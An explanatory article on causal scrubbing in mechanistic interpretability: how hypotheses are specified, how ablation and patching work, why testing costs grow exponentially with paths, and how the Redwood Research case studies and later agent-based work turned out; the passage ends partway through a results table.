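# The computational cost of causal scrubbing on large language models, and what cheaper methods give up

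## Circuits, ablations and how their cost is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs and what each part computes. An explanation of this kind can fit all the evidence a researcher collected and still be wrong. The strictest general test of such explanations is causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022. A researcher first writes down which internal values of the network matter for a behavior and what each of them represents. The test then replaces every value that this hypothesis treats as replaceable with one from another input, all at once, and measures how much of the behavior remains.

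Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on two very small models: a transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, and a two-layer language model. A commenter later listed other uses, mostly on toy models. Researchers rarely run the test on large models, in large part because of computing time, which Redwood Research acknowledged grows exponentially with the size of the explanation in the worst case. One of the method's authors later attributed its limited use to other causes: the code is annoying to write, the scores make explanations look bad, and the field was not much concerned with checking whether its explanations were faithful. On large models, researchers mostly use faster methods that look for the important parts of a network. The ACDC algorithm removes connections one at a time, while attribution patching estimates the effect of every such removal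 from a gradient.

### A language model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every list of numbers it computes between input and output is called an activation. Activations change with the input, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training.

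The model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer contains two kinds of component that take the stream as input and add their output to it. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what those positions hold. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them. GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 model on which researchers did much of the early work, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 124 million parameters, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026).

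Components add to the stream and never overwrite it, so its final value is a plain sum. Write h₀ for the token embeddings (the initial lists of numbers), aₖ for the combined output of the heads in layer k, and mₖ for the output of that layer's MLP. For a model of twelve layers, the formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, derive comes to

h₁₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

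if one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalization. Each aₖ is in turn the sum of twelve head outputs. The same holds partway through the model. A head in layer 9 takes as its input the sum of everything that layers 1 to 8 have added, and the output of some head in layer 2 is one term of that sum. A researcher can swap this one term and leave the others alone.

A computational graph represents the model in this form, with a node for each computation and an edge wherever one node's output feeds another. Each component's input contains a term from every earlier component, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one. The program that runs the model keeps only the running sum and never computes these edges separately.

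*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at 32,000. A hand count reproduces this figure if each head is given three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together set the attention weights, and a value, which sets what the head copies. The heads in layer k can receive 1 + 13(k − 1) earlier outputs, namely the embeddings plus twelve heads and one MLP from each earlier layer. Connecting these to the 36 head inputs of every layer gives 31,320 edges. The MLP inputs add 1,014 and the final output adds 157, for a total of 32,491. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

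The researcher chooses how detailed the graph is. A node may represent a whole attention layer, a head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. A more detailed graph allows more specific claims but has more edges to check.

### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher claims produces a given behavior. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right continuation is "John", the indirect object. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The paper measured success by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored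 higher 99.3% of the time.

To find which components produce this behavior, a researcher compares the first sentence with a second one. The first is the clean input, which shows the behavior. The second is the corrupted input, which has the same form but lacks whatever the behavior depends on. For example, in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a bottle of milk to", neither of the first two names is the obvious answer. Activation patching combines the two runs, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure step by step. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean input while overwriting one activation with the stored one, and looks at the change in the output. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component carried information about the names. A sweep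 repeats this for every component of interest. To patch a single edge, the researcher changes one term in the input of one later component, while all other components still receive the original.

The differences between the two sentences determine what a patch can reveal. Swapping activations that are the same in both, such as those that encode that the sentence is in English, has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise using small differences to explore what each component tracks, and changing all the names to check that a circuit is complete.

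Patching can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting them one at a time misses both, because the other still works, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, only corruption finds them, because restoring one is not enough. Wang and colleagues found similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads take over copying the name only after an experimenter has knocked out the heads that normally do it.

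Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads by working backward from the output with patches of this kind. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. Their signal leads a second group to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit contains 1.1% of all nodes if a head at each token position counts as a separate node. The experiments did not intervene on the MLP layers, so the explanation covers only the attention heads.

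### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

A circuit also implies that the rest of the network should not matter. Researchers check this by ablating the rest, which means replacing its activations with values that should be uninformative. These values have to be chosen carefully.

Zero ablation, the simplest option, sets the activation to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes it as still common for single heads. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's usual size as a sort of constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this and found the results of zero ablation noisy. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set, in their case sentences with three unrelated names. This preserves what those sentences have in common and removes what varies between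 them.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one the same component produces on another input from the dataset. It works like activation patching, except that the other input is drawn at random instead of carefully matched. Causal scrubbing uses this method because of how Redwood Research interprets the claim that a component is unimportant. They take it to mean that the component's output holds no task-relevant information about the particular input, though the network may still use that output. A resampled activation fits this claim closely because it comes from the distribution of values the component normally produces and lacks only the link to the current input.

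The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives examples of how mean and zero ablation can mislead. If a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, where the network has never operated and its response is unpredictable. If the network happens to produce a larger output there, mean ablation will seem to harm a model whose predictions were already too high and improve one whose predictions were too low, even when the component is irrelevant to the task. In another example, a model has learned to use a backup because a module was occasionally dropped during training. Setting the module to zero triggers the backup, so performance hardly changes and the module seems useless. Resampling gives the model a plausible but wrong value, which doesn't trigger the backup, so performance drops as it should. The appendix calls this example somewhat unrealistic, but the backup heads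 in GPT-2 small are similar enough that the concern seems fair.

Resampling has a better rationale than zero or mean ablation, but a high faithfulness score under it is still only evidence for a circuit. Faithfulness scores measure how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that they shift with seemingly minor details of the ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) creates candidate circuits of equal size by replacing some components of reference circuits with outside ones. The faithfulness score sometimes ranked the candidate with worse held-out behavior above the better one, under resampling as well as under zero and mean ablation.

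### Testing a hypothesis and searching for one

Researchers use the same patches for what Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory and confirmatory work. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time to see which are involved in a behavior. In confirmatory work, they already have a circuit in mind, and they patch many components at once to check that the behavior persists. Heimersheim and Nanda give causal scrubbing as an example of confirmatory work.

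A search needs a model, a set of inputs and a measure of success. A test also needs a hypothesis, which someone has to think of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* names this as a clear limitation of a related family of tests, because researchers who try the wrong hypotheses may never find the structure that is there. Conmy and colleagues treat ACDC as a search method and describe their work as finding an outline of an algorithm rather than verifying one.

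A search also produces a different kind of result, a list of components or edges. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the causal scrubbing post by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, notes that ordinary ablations suit claims about which components matter but reveal little about what information each one processes. For example, ablation suits the claim that a certain head belongs to the name circuit. Testing whether the head signals the position of a repeated name requires swapping in activations from other sentences where the repeated name is in the same position, and checking that nothing changes.

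In practice, searching for a circuit and testing one overlap. Commenters on Redwood Research's post pointed out that resampling one node after another, back from the output, is a decent way to find a circuit, and people who search usually run some check afterwards. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a gradient-based method to rank edges in several models, the largest of them Gemma-3-27B, while the models graded texts. It then restored the top-ranked edges in a corrupted run. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 edges or fewer brought back nearly all of the grading signal. That is good evidence that the edges suffice, on models far larger than any in Redwood Research's own experiments, but it doesn't show what information passes along them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also warns that discovery methods often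 scan many candidates and refine them along the way, which can make a score from a fixed sample misleading.

### Forward passes as the unit of cost

A forward pass is one run of the model on one input, from tokens to output. By the usual rule of thumb it takes

2 × parameters × tokens

floating-point operations, that is, additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The factor of two arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and then only that fraction counts.) The rule ignores the comparison of tokens with one another inside the attention heads, which is a small item for short prompts and a large one for very long ones.

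A backward pass follows a forward pass and computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change with a small change in each internal value. It takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the activation gradients and one for the parameter gradients. A researcher who needs only the activation gradients can skip the second, so two forward passes' worth of compute is a conservative estimate.

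The example sentence about John and Mary has 16 tokens, counting the comma. One forward pass of GPT-2 small on it takes 2 × 124 million × 16, or about 4 billion operations. Patching each of the 144 heads in turn takes 144 passes, plus one to store the corrupted activations and one for the unpatched baseline. That comes to about 580 billion operations for a single pair of sentences. Patching all 32,491 edges separately takes about 129 trillion operations. Recomputing only the layers after the patch can save some of this computation.

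Counting in passes separates the number of passes, which depends on the method and the graph, from the compute each pass takes, which depends on the size of the model and the length of the input. One pass through a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 218 times as much compute as one through GPT-2 small on a sentence of the same length. Larger models usually also have more edges to patch.

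## What a causal scrubbing hypothesis must specify

An explanation such as "some heads detect that a name occurs twice" is too loose for causal scrubbing because it doesn't specify which activations a program may exchange. Redwood Research therefore defines a hypothesis as three objects, (G, I, c), for a particular dataset and function f. The function maps each input to a single number, usually the model's loss, which measures how wrong its prediction is. The hypothesis has to account for the average of f over the dataset.

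### The two graphs and the correspondence

G is a computational graph of the model, including the step that computes the loss from the model's output. The researcher may redraw this graph by splitting a sum into its terms, merging several components into one node, or copying a node. The redrawn graph must still give the same result as f on every input in the dataset, because otherwise the test would measure a different model.

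The interpretation, I, is a second graph, usually much smaller. Its nodes compute things that a person can understand, such as whether a string starts with an open parenthesis. It has to be a working program in which every node returns a definite value for any input in the dataset. The interpretation may give the wrong answer on some inputs, in which case the hypothesis implies that the model makes the same mistakes.

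The correspondence c is an injective graph homomorphism that assigns each node of I to a node of G, input to input and output to output. "Injective" means that no two nodes of I are assigned the same node of G. "Homomorphism" means that if one node feeds another in I, the first node's partner in G must feed the second's. Any node or edge of G without a partner in I counts as unimportant for the behavior. The correspondence doesn't include a formula for turning a value in I into an activation.

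### Which swaps a hypothesis permits

Redwood Research illustrates this with a small model that takes three numbers and predicts a label, True or False. Components A, B and C each process the input, and D combines their results. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one of these numbers exceeds 3. Also under the hypothesis, the third number and component C don't matter.

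The hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. The first exchanges activations that have the same meaning under the hypothesis. In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number exceeds 3 in both, so A's activations on the two inputs should be interchangeable, and so should D's. B's activations are not, because the second number exceeds 3 only in the first input. The second kind of swap replaces whatever the hypothesis treats as unimportant. A's second and third numbers can come from any input, as can B's first and third numbers and the whole activation of C.

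All inputs that give a node of I the same value form an equivalence class, and the test may swap activations freely within a class. Suppose the dataset contains all 1,000 combinations of three digits from 0 to 9. If the first number is 5, A's activation can come from any of 600 inputs. D's activation can come from 840 inputs if its value is True, and C's can come from any of the 1,000. If the researcher had claimed that A carries the exact first number, only 100 inputs would qualify for A. The test can make more swaps at a node that keeps less information under the hypothesis.

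The algorithm applies these swaps recursively, from the output back to the input. One run might start with (5, 6, 7), for which D should be True:

- The algorithm draws another input for which D should be True, say (1, 8, 2). There A should be False and B True.
- For A, it draws an input whose first number is at most 3, say (2, 9, 5). It keeps the 2 and takes A's other two numbers from a random input.
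- For B, it draws an input whose second number exceeds 3, say (0, 6, 1). It keeps the 6 and again fills in the rest at random.
- It runs C on a random input and lets D combine the three activations.

By now no component has received the original input, but the model should still predict True if the hypothesis is right. The algorithm repeats this for many starting inputs and compares the resulting average of f with the original.

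Every draw in this procedure depends on the hypothesis. To replace A's activation, the program evaluates A's partner in I on the current input and on the rest of the dataset, then picks an input that gives the same value. I defines the classes of matching inputs, and c determines which activation belongs to which class.

The values must match exactly, which is a problem for quantities that vary continuously. If a component encodes temperature, researchers may want to swap 20.1 degrees for 20.2, but causal scrubbing does not allow this. Redwood Research experimented with a generalized version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but left several conceptual problems unresolved. The dataset must also contain other inputs with matching values. Redwood Research notes that web text probably contains only one sequence with a given first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a given last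 name at three other positions. With no other sequence to swap in, the claim goes untested unless someone can generate more.

### Choices that an informal explanation leaves open

A formal hypothesis must specify how to divide the model into nodes, which a prose description of a circuit can leave open. If later components use a head's output for two different purposes, the researcher can copy the head's node and give each copy its own counterpart in I. If several heads jointly compute one feature, the researcher can merge them into one node, so that their replacement activations always come from the same input, or keep them separate, so that the activations can come from different inputs.

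Some claims concern only part of an activation. To test the claim that a feature lies in a certain subspace, the researcher rewrites the activation as the sum of its projection onto that subspace and a remainder, and gives only the projection a counterpart in the hypothesis. Similarly, to test a numerical claim, the researcher writes a formula that predicts the activation, splits the activation into the prediction and the prediction error, and resamples the error. If the formula is poor, the error contains information that the model needs, and the score drops.

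These rewrites can be abused. Redwood Research notes in its appendix that the rules allow a researcher to rewrite f as a lookup table of its own results, or as the constant zero if the model performs perfectly. Neither rewrite explains anything. The test only checks whether an explanation is faithful, so people still have to judge whether it is useful.

Another choice is how many random inputs should supply the replacements for unimportant activations. Suppose R and S feed into node V, X and Y feed into node Z, and none of the four matters. Their replacements could all come from one random input, from one input for each pair, or from four different inputs. Redwood Research considers all three options reasonable but says they test subtly different hypotheses, with more independent draws testing a stronger claim. Its default is one random input for all the unimportant activations that feed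 the same node. With a separate draw for each activation, the result would depend on whether the hypothesis represented an attention layer as one node or as eight heads, and later components would receive combinations of activations that never occur together in normal use.

Sampling from separate inputs can improve the score of a model that ought to get worse. Suppose two sources of random error normally come from the same input and reinforce each other. If the test samples them separately, they partly average out, and the scrubbed model looks more accurate than it should.

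Finally, the researcher needs a metric. Redwood Research uses loss recovered:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model loss)

The shuffled loss comes from pairing the model's outputs with the labels of other inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well on average as the original, and 0% means its average loss equals the shuffled loss. Scores can fall outside this range, and the appendix describes the percentage as an arithmetic aid more than a real fraction.

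Because the metric compares averages, a scrubbed model can match the original's score with quite different outputs. Redwood Research chose this deliberately, because part of any model's behavior is noise, and comparing outputs one by one would require explaining the noise too. A commenter on the appendix objected, giving the example of a network that computes a sine curve, evaluated on data where the correct answer is always zero. A scrubbed model that computed a cosine would score 100%, since sine and cosine are equally far from zero on average. One of the authors replied that a researcher using this metric is only trying to explain why the network predicts zero as badly as it does. Someone who wants to explain why it computes a sine should measure the distance from a sine.

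### The induction-head study

The companion post to *Causal scrubbing*, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, documents the work behind one explanation. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP layers. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", the head finds the earlier "urs" token and copies the "ley" that followed it.

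In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head in the second layer compares these records with the current token to find the position to copy from. Its query and value inputs come directly from the token embeddings, and its key input comes from the previous-token head.

Before testing this, the researchers identified two induction heads and one previous-token head from their attention patterns. From web text, they selected predictions that follow tokens for which induction helps more than statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. They also chose a baseline specific to this study, in which the induction heads receive other text. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and each score is the share of that 0.053 difference that a hypothesis recovers. A score of zero therefore represents a model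 without working induction heads rather than one with shuffled labels, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the parenthesis classifier.

The standard explanation restored 35%. The researchers then revised it five times, testing the query, key and value claims separately and together:

| Version of the hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
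| Includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describes three of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

Each revision began with a guess about what the previous version had left out. First-layer heads often attend to their own position, which changes a token's representation in a predictable way before it reaches the induction head. The induction heads also seemed to respond more strongly when several tokens in a row matched, which led to the three-token window.

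The next problem was a group of three heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Their average attention pattern looks nothing like their pattern on any particular text, so scrubbing the attention pattern lowered the score a lot. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head alone raised the score to 91%, but the researchers disliked this version because it contained so few claims about what the heads do. They then noticed that attending to a copy of a token has the same effect as attending to the token itself. They used this rule instead of leaving the heads alone, accepting a lower score of 86%, the figure in the main post, for a more specific explanation.

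The last revision covered cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as around curly quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at periods. It restored 89%, but the researchers called it clearly somewhat wrong because it groups together exceptions that work differently.

Even here, the researchers did not write out (G, I, c) in full. They considered the formal hypotheses fairly trivial and "cumbersome to work with". In effect, I was a copy of G without the unimportant edges, and every node passed on its full value. The scores mostly support claims about which paths carry the information, and provide little evidence about what that information represents. Only the last revision made real use of equivalence classes, by exchanging attention patterns between positions that were both typical or both exceptional.

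All this work went into one behavior of a two-layer model. The joint test was also more demanding than the separate tests. Each of the three original claims scored at least 51% when tested alone, but together they restored only 35%.

### How false hypotheses can pass

A high score supports only the equivalence classes. In the small example, a researcher might have claimed that A computes whether the first number is 3 or less. This reverses the label but divides the inputs into the same two groups, so the test makes the same swaps and gives the same score. Similarly, if a single node of I stands for "this block sorts the list", any sorting procedure passes. To test which procedure the model uses, the researcher has to give each step its own node.

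A hypothesis that rules nothing out also passes. If I is a copy of G, every node keeps all of its information, so the test can exchange only identical activations and the score is 100%. A score therefore means little unless one also knows how much the hypothesis ruled out. Redwood Research prefers specific explanations but has no measure of specificity. One tentative idea was to limit how far a hypothesis may restrict the random draws.

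The test also cannot distinguish between features that always occur together in the dataset. If every string that starts with an open parenthesis also ends with a closed one, a hypothesis can mislabel a detector for the first property as a detector for the second and still pass. A more varied dataset would solve this, but only if the researcher thinks of the alternative feature.

A more serious problem is that a hypothesis can score well by including information that the model doesn't have. Redwood Research gives an example in which a model receives a number and has to predict the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number. The model cannot compute the hash. Half of the inputs are marked EASY, where a correct answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. The others are marked HARD, where a correct answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores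 0. The model's best strategy is to guess on EASY inputs, for an average of 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" on HARD ones. Its average over all inputs is then 0.25 points.

Now suppose that someone proposes a false hypothesis. On EASY inputs, the model outputs its guess, and on HARD inputs, it outputs the correct answer. The test replaces each input with a random one that has the same value under this hypothesis. If zeros and ones are equally common, the results are as follows:

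- For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, half of the replacements are other HARD inputs, on which the model answers "I don't know" and earns 0. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. That happens to be correct for the original input, so it earns 10. The average is 5.
- For an EASY input, half of the replacements are HARD and earn 0. The others lead to the same guess as before and earn 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.25.

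The scrubbed model averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the original model's average. The hypothesis contained the correct answers for the HARD inputs, and the swaps passed them on to the model. A correct hypothesis should leave the average unchanged, so researchers would notice a gap this large. A smaller gain of the same kind is more dangerous because it could offset the drop in score caused by leaving something important out of the hypothesis.

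Errors can also cancel without any such leak. For example, suppose a model adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is equally often 1 or −1, and its answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly claims that the last entry has no effect. In half of all swaps, the entry stays the same and the error remains 2. In a quarter, 1 becomes −1, which lowers the answer by 2 and removes the error. In the last quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false claim scores 100%. Comparing the errors on individual inputs would expose the mistake.

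However, comparing individual outputs doesn't help in every case. One of the authors gave the example of a model that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation with a single sin(x) gives the right output every time but misses two of the three parts. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, some heads counteract the heads that copy the right name. An explanation that leaves out the counteracting heads can overestimate how much the copying heads contribute, and the researcher may then not notice that other helpful components are missing.

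Redwood Research suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. As a remedy, it proposes letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. This would catch the hash example and similar ones, but nobody had worked out what to do if the adversary divides up the model in a way that conflicts with the original graph.

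### Shlegeris on what the scores mean

A few months after Redwood Research published its post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, commented on it that his biggest regret was thinking he could interpret the scores. He could not tell whether a score of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right but lacked some minor factors. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. He suggested using the score as a target when looking for explanations, then judging the explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

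In a later review, he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. He also doubted that anything simpler could produce a single number for a whole explanation, because that requires making all the interventions at once. But he thought the work had mainly produced negative results. Induction heads had turned out to be more complicated than many researchers claimed, and the explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with names did only moderately well. Redwood Research gave up interpretability research a few months later, partly because of these results.

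Shlegeris blamed the method's limited use on its awkward code, the low scores it gave, and Redwood Research's failure to persuade many people that a low score means an explanation is unfaithful in a way that matters. By then he believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size, and that nobody was likely to. He advised researchers to judge their methods by performance on practical tasks instead.

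One commenter agreed that low scores had put people off but thought the review undersold the method. He wrote his own version of the test and found that an existing explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits without labels, and someone suggested in reply that Shlegeris had only meant explanations that people can fully understand. These successes suggest that the test can give a good score when a good explanation exists, but they all involve small networks, so they don't contradict Shlegeris's view of larger ones.

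### Hypotheses written by language models

Redwood Research hoped in 2022 that AI systems might one day write the explanations. Several groups have since built agents (language models that can plan experiments and run code) to do part of this work. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had agents propose competing explanations of single features inside a model and test them repeatedly with targeted prompts. This gave sharper explanations than asking for a label once. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) works on a single component, such as one attention head. It is instructed to propose two to five hypotheses after each new result and test them with patching experiments.

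*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to explaining a whole circuit. Its system, HyVE, takes an already located circuit and studies its components one by one. For each component, it looks at the activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test that role. If the test fails, it tries again. The paper evaluates HyVE on 84 small transformers whose inner workings are known because they were trained to match a given program.

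With the best of four language models for each measure, HyVE assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad categories and correctly described the task of 83% of the circuits. Its descriptions of what individual components do were less reliable, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses, and that most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or hypotheses that remained unresolved. The share of code that ran without errors ranged from 52% to 93% across models, so the coding failures, at least, look fixable.

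These circuits were tiny, averaging about two components. The best agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a separate trial on a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers. Published circuits like this one are a weaker test because, as Khan and colleagues note, an agent may simply remember what experts wrote about them.

HyVE can spare a researcher some of the guesswork about what components do, but it produces only a category and a short note for each component, plus a description of the task. For causal scrubbing, someone would still have to turn each note into a function that returns a value for every input, decide how to divide the graph, and combine everything into one hypothesis. An agent that writes code could plausibly do this too. But HyVE tests its claims one component at a time, and in the induction-head study, claims that did fairly well when tested separately did much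 worse when tested together.

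## Why one test needs so many forward passes

Causal scrubbing takes a lot of compute because it tests all the claims of a hypothesis together. A patching sweep takes one forward pass per component, so a researcher knows the total in advance. In causal scrubbing, a single measurement can combine activations from dozens of inputs, or trillions in the worst case. The number depends mainly on how many paths the hypothesis contains from input to output.

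### The algorithm step by step

Chan and colleagues give the algorithm as a short recursive function called `run_scrub`. It takes a node of the interpretation I and a reference input, and returns an activation for the corresponding node of the model's graph G. This activation may come from quite different inputs, but under the hypothesis it means the same as the one the reference input would have produced. The function has five steps:

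1. If the node is the input node, return the reference input.
2. Otherwise, draw one random input from the dataset. It will serve all the unimportant parents of the node, which are the components that feed it in G without playing a part in the hypothesis.
3. For each unimportant parent, take its activation from an ordinary run on the random input.
4. For each important parent, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on the value of that parent in I. Then call `run_scrub` on the parent, with the new input as its reference.
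5. Compute the node from the activations collected in this way, and return the result.

An outer loop draws a reference input, calls the function on the output node, and repeats this many times. The average result is the score before any rescaling. When the metric is a loss, the correct label comes from the reference input, which the model may never process.

In the earlier example with three digits, one scrubbed output combined parts of five inputs, and two more served only to determine which draws were allowed. Mixing inputs does not in itself add much computation. A, B, C and D each ran once, so the model did about as much work as in one ordinary forward pass.

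Redwood Research justifies the separate draws with a proof, in its appendix, that they preserve the joint distribution of the values entering each node of I. For example, two features that usually occur together and feed the same node still usually occur together after scrubbing. Of all the ways to choose inputs that satisfy this condition, the algorithm's is the most random, in the sense of having the highest entropy. Reusing one draw in several places would take less compute, but it would preserve correlations that the hypothesis gives no reason to preserve.

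### One visit for each path

The number of forward passes starts to grow when a component feeds more than one later component. For example, a graph might have an input A, a component B that receives A, a component C that receives A and B, and an output D that receives B and C. Three paths then lead from input to output: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D.

An ordinary forward pass computes each node once. If the hypothesis includes the whole graph, `run_scrub` starts at D and calls itself on B and on C. The call on C makes another call on B, with a different reference input. The program therefore computes B twice and reaches the input three times. In general, it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output.

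Treeification shows these repeated visits by redrawing the graph as a tree with two copies of B, one feeding D and the other feeding C, and three copies of A. If all three copies of A receive the same input, the tree gives the same output as the original graph. The algorithm doesn't need to build this tree, because its recursive calls trace the paths one by one.

The copies let the output mix more inputs. Suppose a researcher runs the original graph on input 1, then replaces B with its value on input 2 and C with its value on input 3. D receives only B and C, so input 1 no longer affects the output, which mixes two inputs. No set of replacements using activations stored from ordinary runs can mix three. In the tree, the first copy of B can take its value on input 1 and feed D, while the second takes its value on input 2 and feeds C along with A's value on input 3. All three inputs then affect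 the output, but the researcher has to compute C from a combination of values that no ordinary run produces.

The same counting works for larger graphs. Take L layers of h nodes each, where every node receives the input and the outputs of all earlier layers, and the output node receives everything. A path can pass through at most one node in each layer, because nodes in the same layer don't feed each other. At each layer it either goes through one of the h nodes or skips the layer, which makes 1 + h options. Over all layers, this gives

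number of paths = (1 + h)^L

The four-node graph has two layers of one node each, so the formula gives four paths. The graph has only three because it has no direct edge from A to D.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. If a hypothesis included all of these heads and all the edges between them, it would have 13^12 paths, or about 23 trillion, because at each layer a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all. Including the MLPs doubles the options at every layer, since a path can also go through or skip the MLP that follows the heads. This raises the total to 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion.

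With heads only, the program runs each head in the last layer once and each head in the first layer 13^11 times, for a total of 13^12 − 1 head runs. A forward pass runs all 144 heads once, so one scrubbed output would take roughly as much computing time as 160 billion forward passes. A program that started a complete forward pass for every path would need 23 trillion. The test is infeasible either way, and a score requires an average over many such outputs.

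### Why a sparse hypothesis stays cheap

This worst case assumes that every component matters to every later one. In most hypotheses, far fewer connections matter, and `run_scrub` calls itself only on important parents. For unimportant parents, it takes the activations from an ordinary run and stops there. The compute required therefore depends on the number of paths through the interpretation. In the worst case, it grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation, which can be much smaller than the model.

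The number of forward passes depends on the interpretation's edges as much as on its nodes. Suppose two hypotheses include the same 12 heads, one in each layer of GPT-2 small. In the first, the heads form a chain in which each head matters only to the next, so there is a single path. The program draws one input for the start of the chain and one random input for the unimportant parents of each later node, 13 inputs in all. In the second, each head receives the original input directly and matters to every later head and to the output, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 paths.

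A vague hypothesis usually takes less computation to test than a detailed one. It may treat a head and everything that leads up to it as one node, so the program runs one input through that whole part of the model. If the researcher specifies where the head gets its information, the program has to go a level deeper and draw separate inputs there.

### The parenthesis classifier

Redwood Research's study of the parenthesis classifier shows how quickly the number of draws grows. The model reads strings of up to 40 parentheses and has three layers with two attention heads each. A string is balanced if it has as many open as closed parentheses (the count test) and, reading from the right, the open ones never outnumber the closed ones (the horizon test).

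Before using causal scrubbing, the researchers had worked out an informal explanation. Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer, computes at each position what share of the parentheses from there to the end are open. The MLP layers turn this share into a yes or no for each test. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the result of the count test to the position where the model gives its answer, while head 2.1 combines the horizon test's results from all positions.

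The first formal hypothesis covered only the last part of this. It claimed that three heads affect the answer directly, and that 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test and 2.1 the horizon test. Each scrubbed output mixed four strings, one for each of these heads and a random one for everything else. The researchers then revised the hypothesis in several directions:

| Version of the hypothesis | Strings mixed | Loss | Loss recovered |
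|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the two tests | 4 | 0.52 | 88% |
| Count heads also check that the first parenthesis is open | 4 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Count heads get their information from head 0.0 | 10 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Head 2.1 combines one result from each position | about 45 | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a better formula for the share of open parentheses | about 45 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Claims about both kinds of head together | about 50 | 1.22 | 72% |

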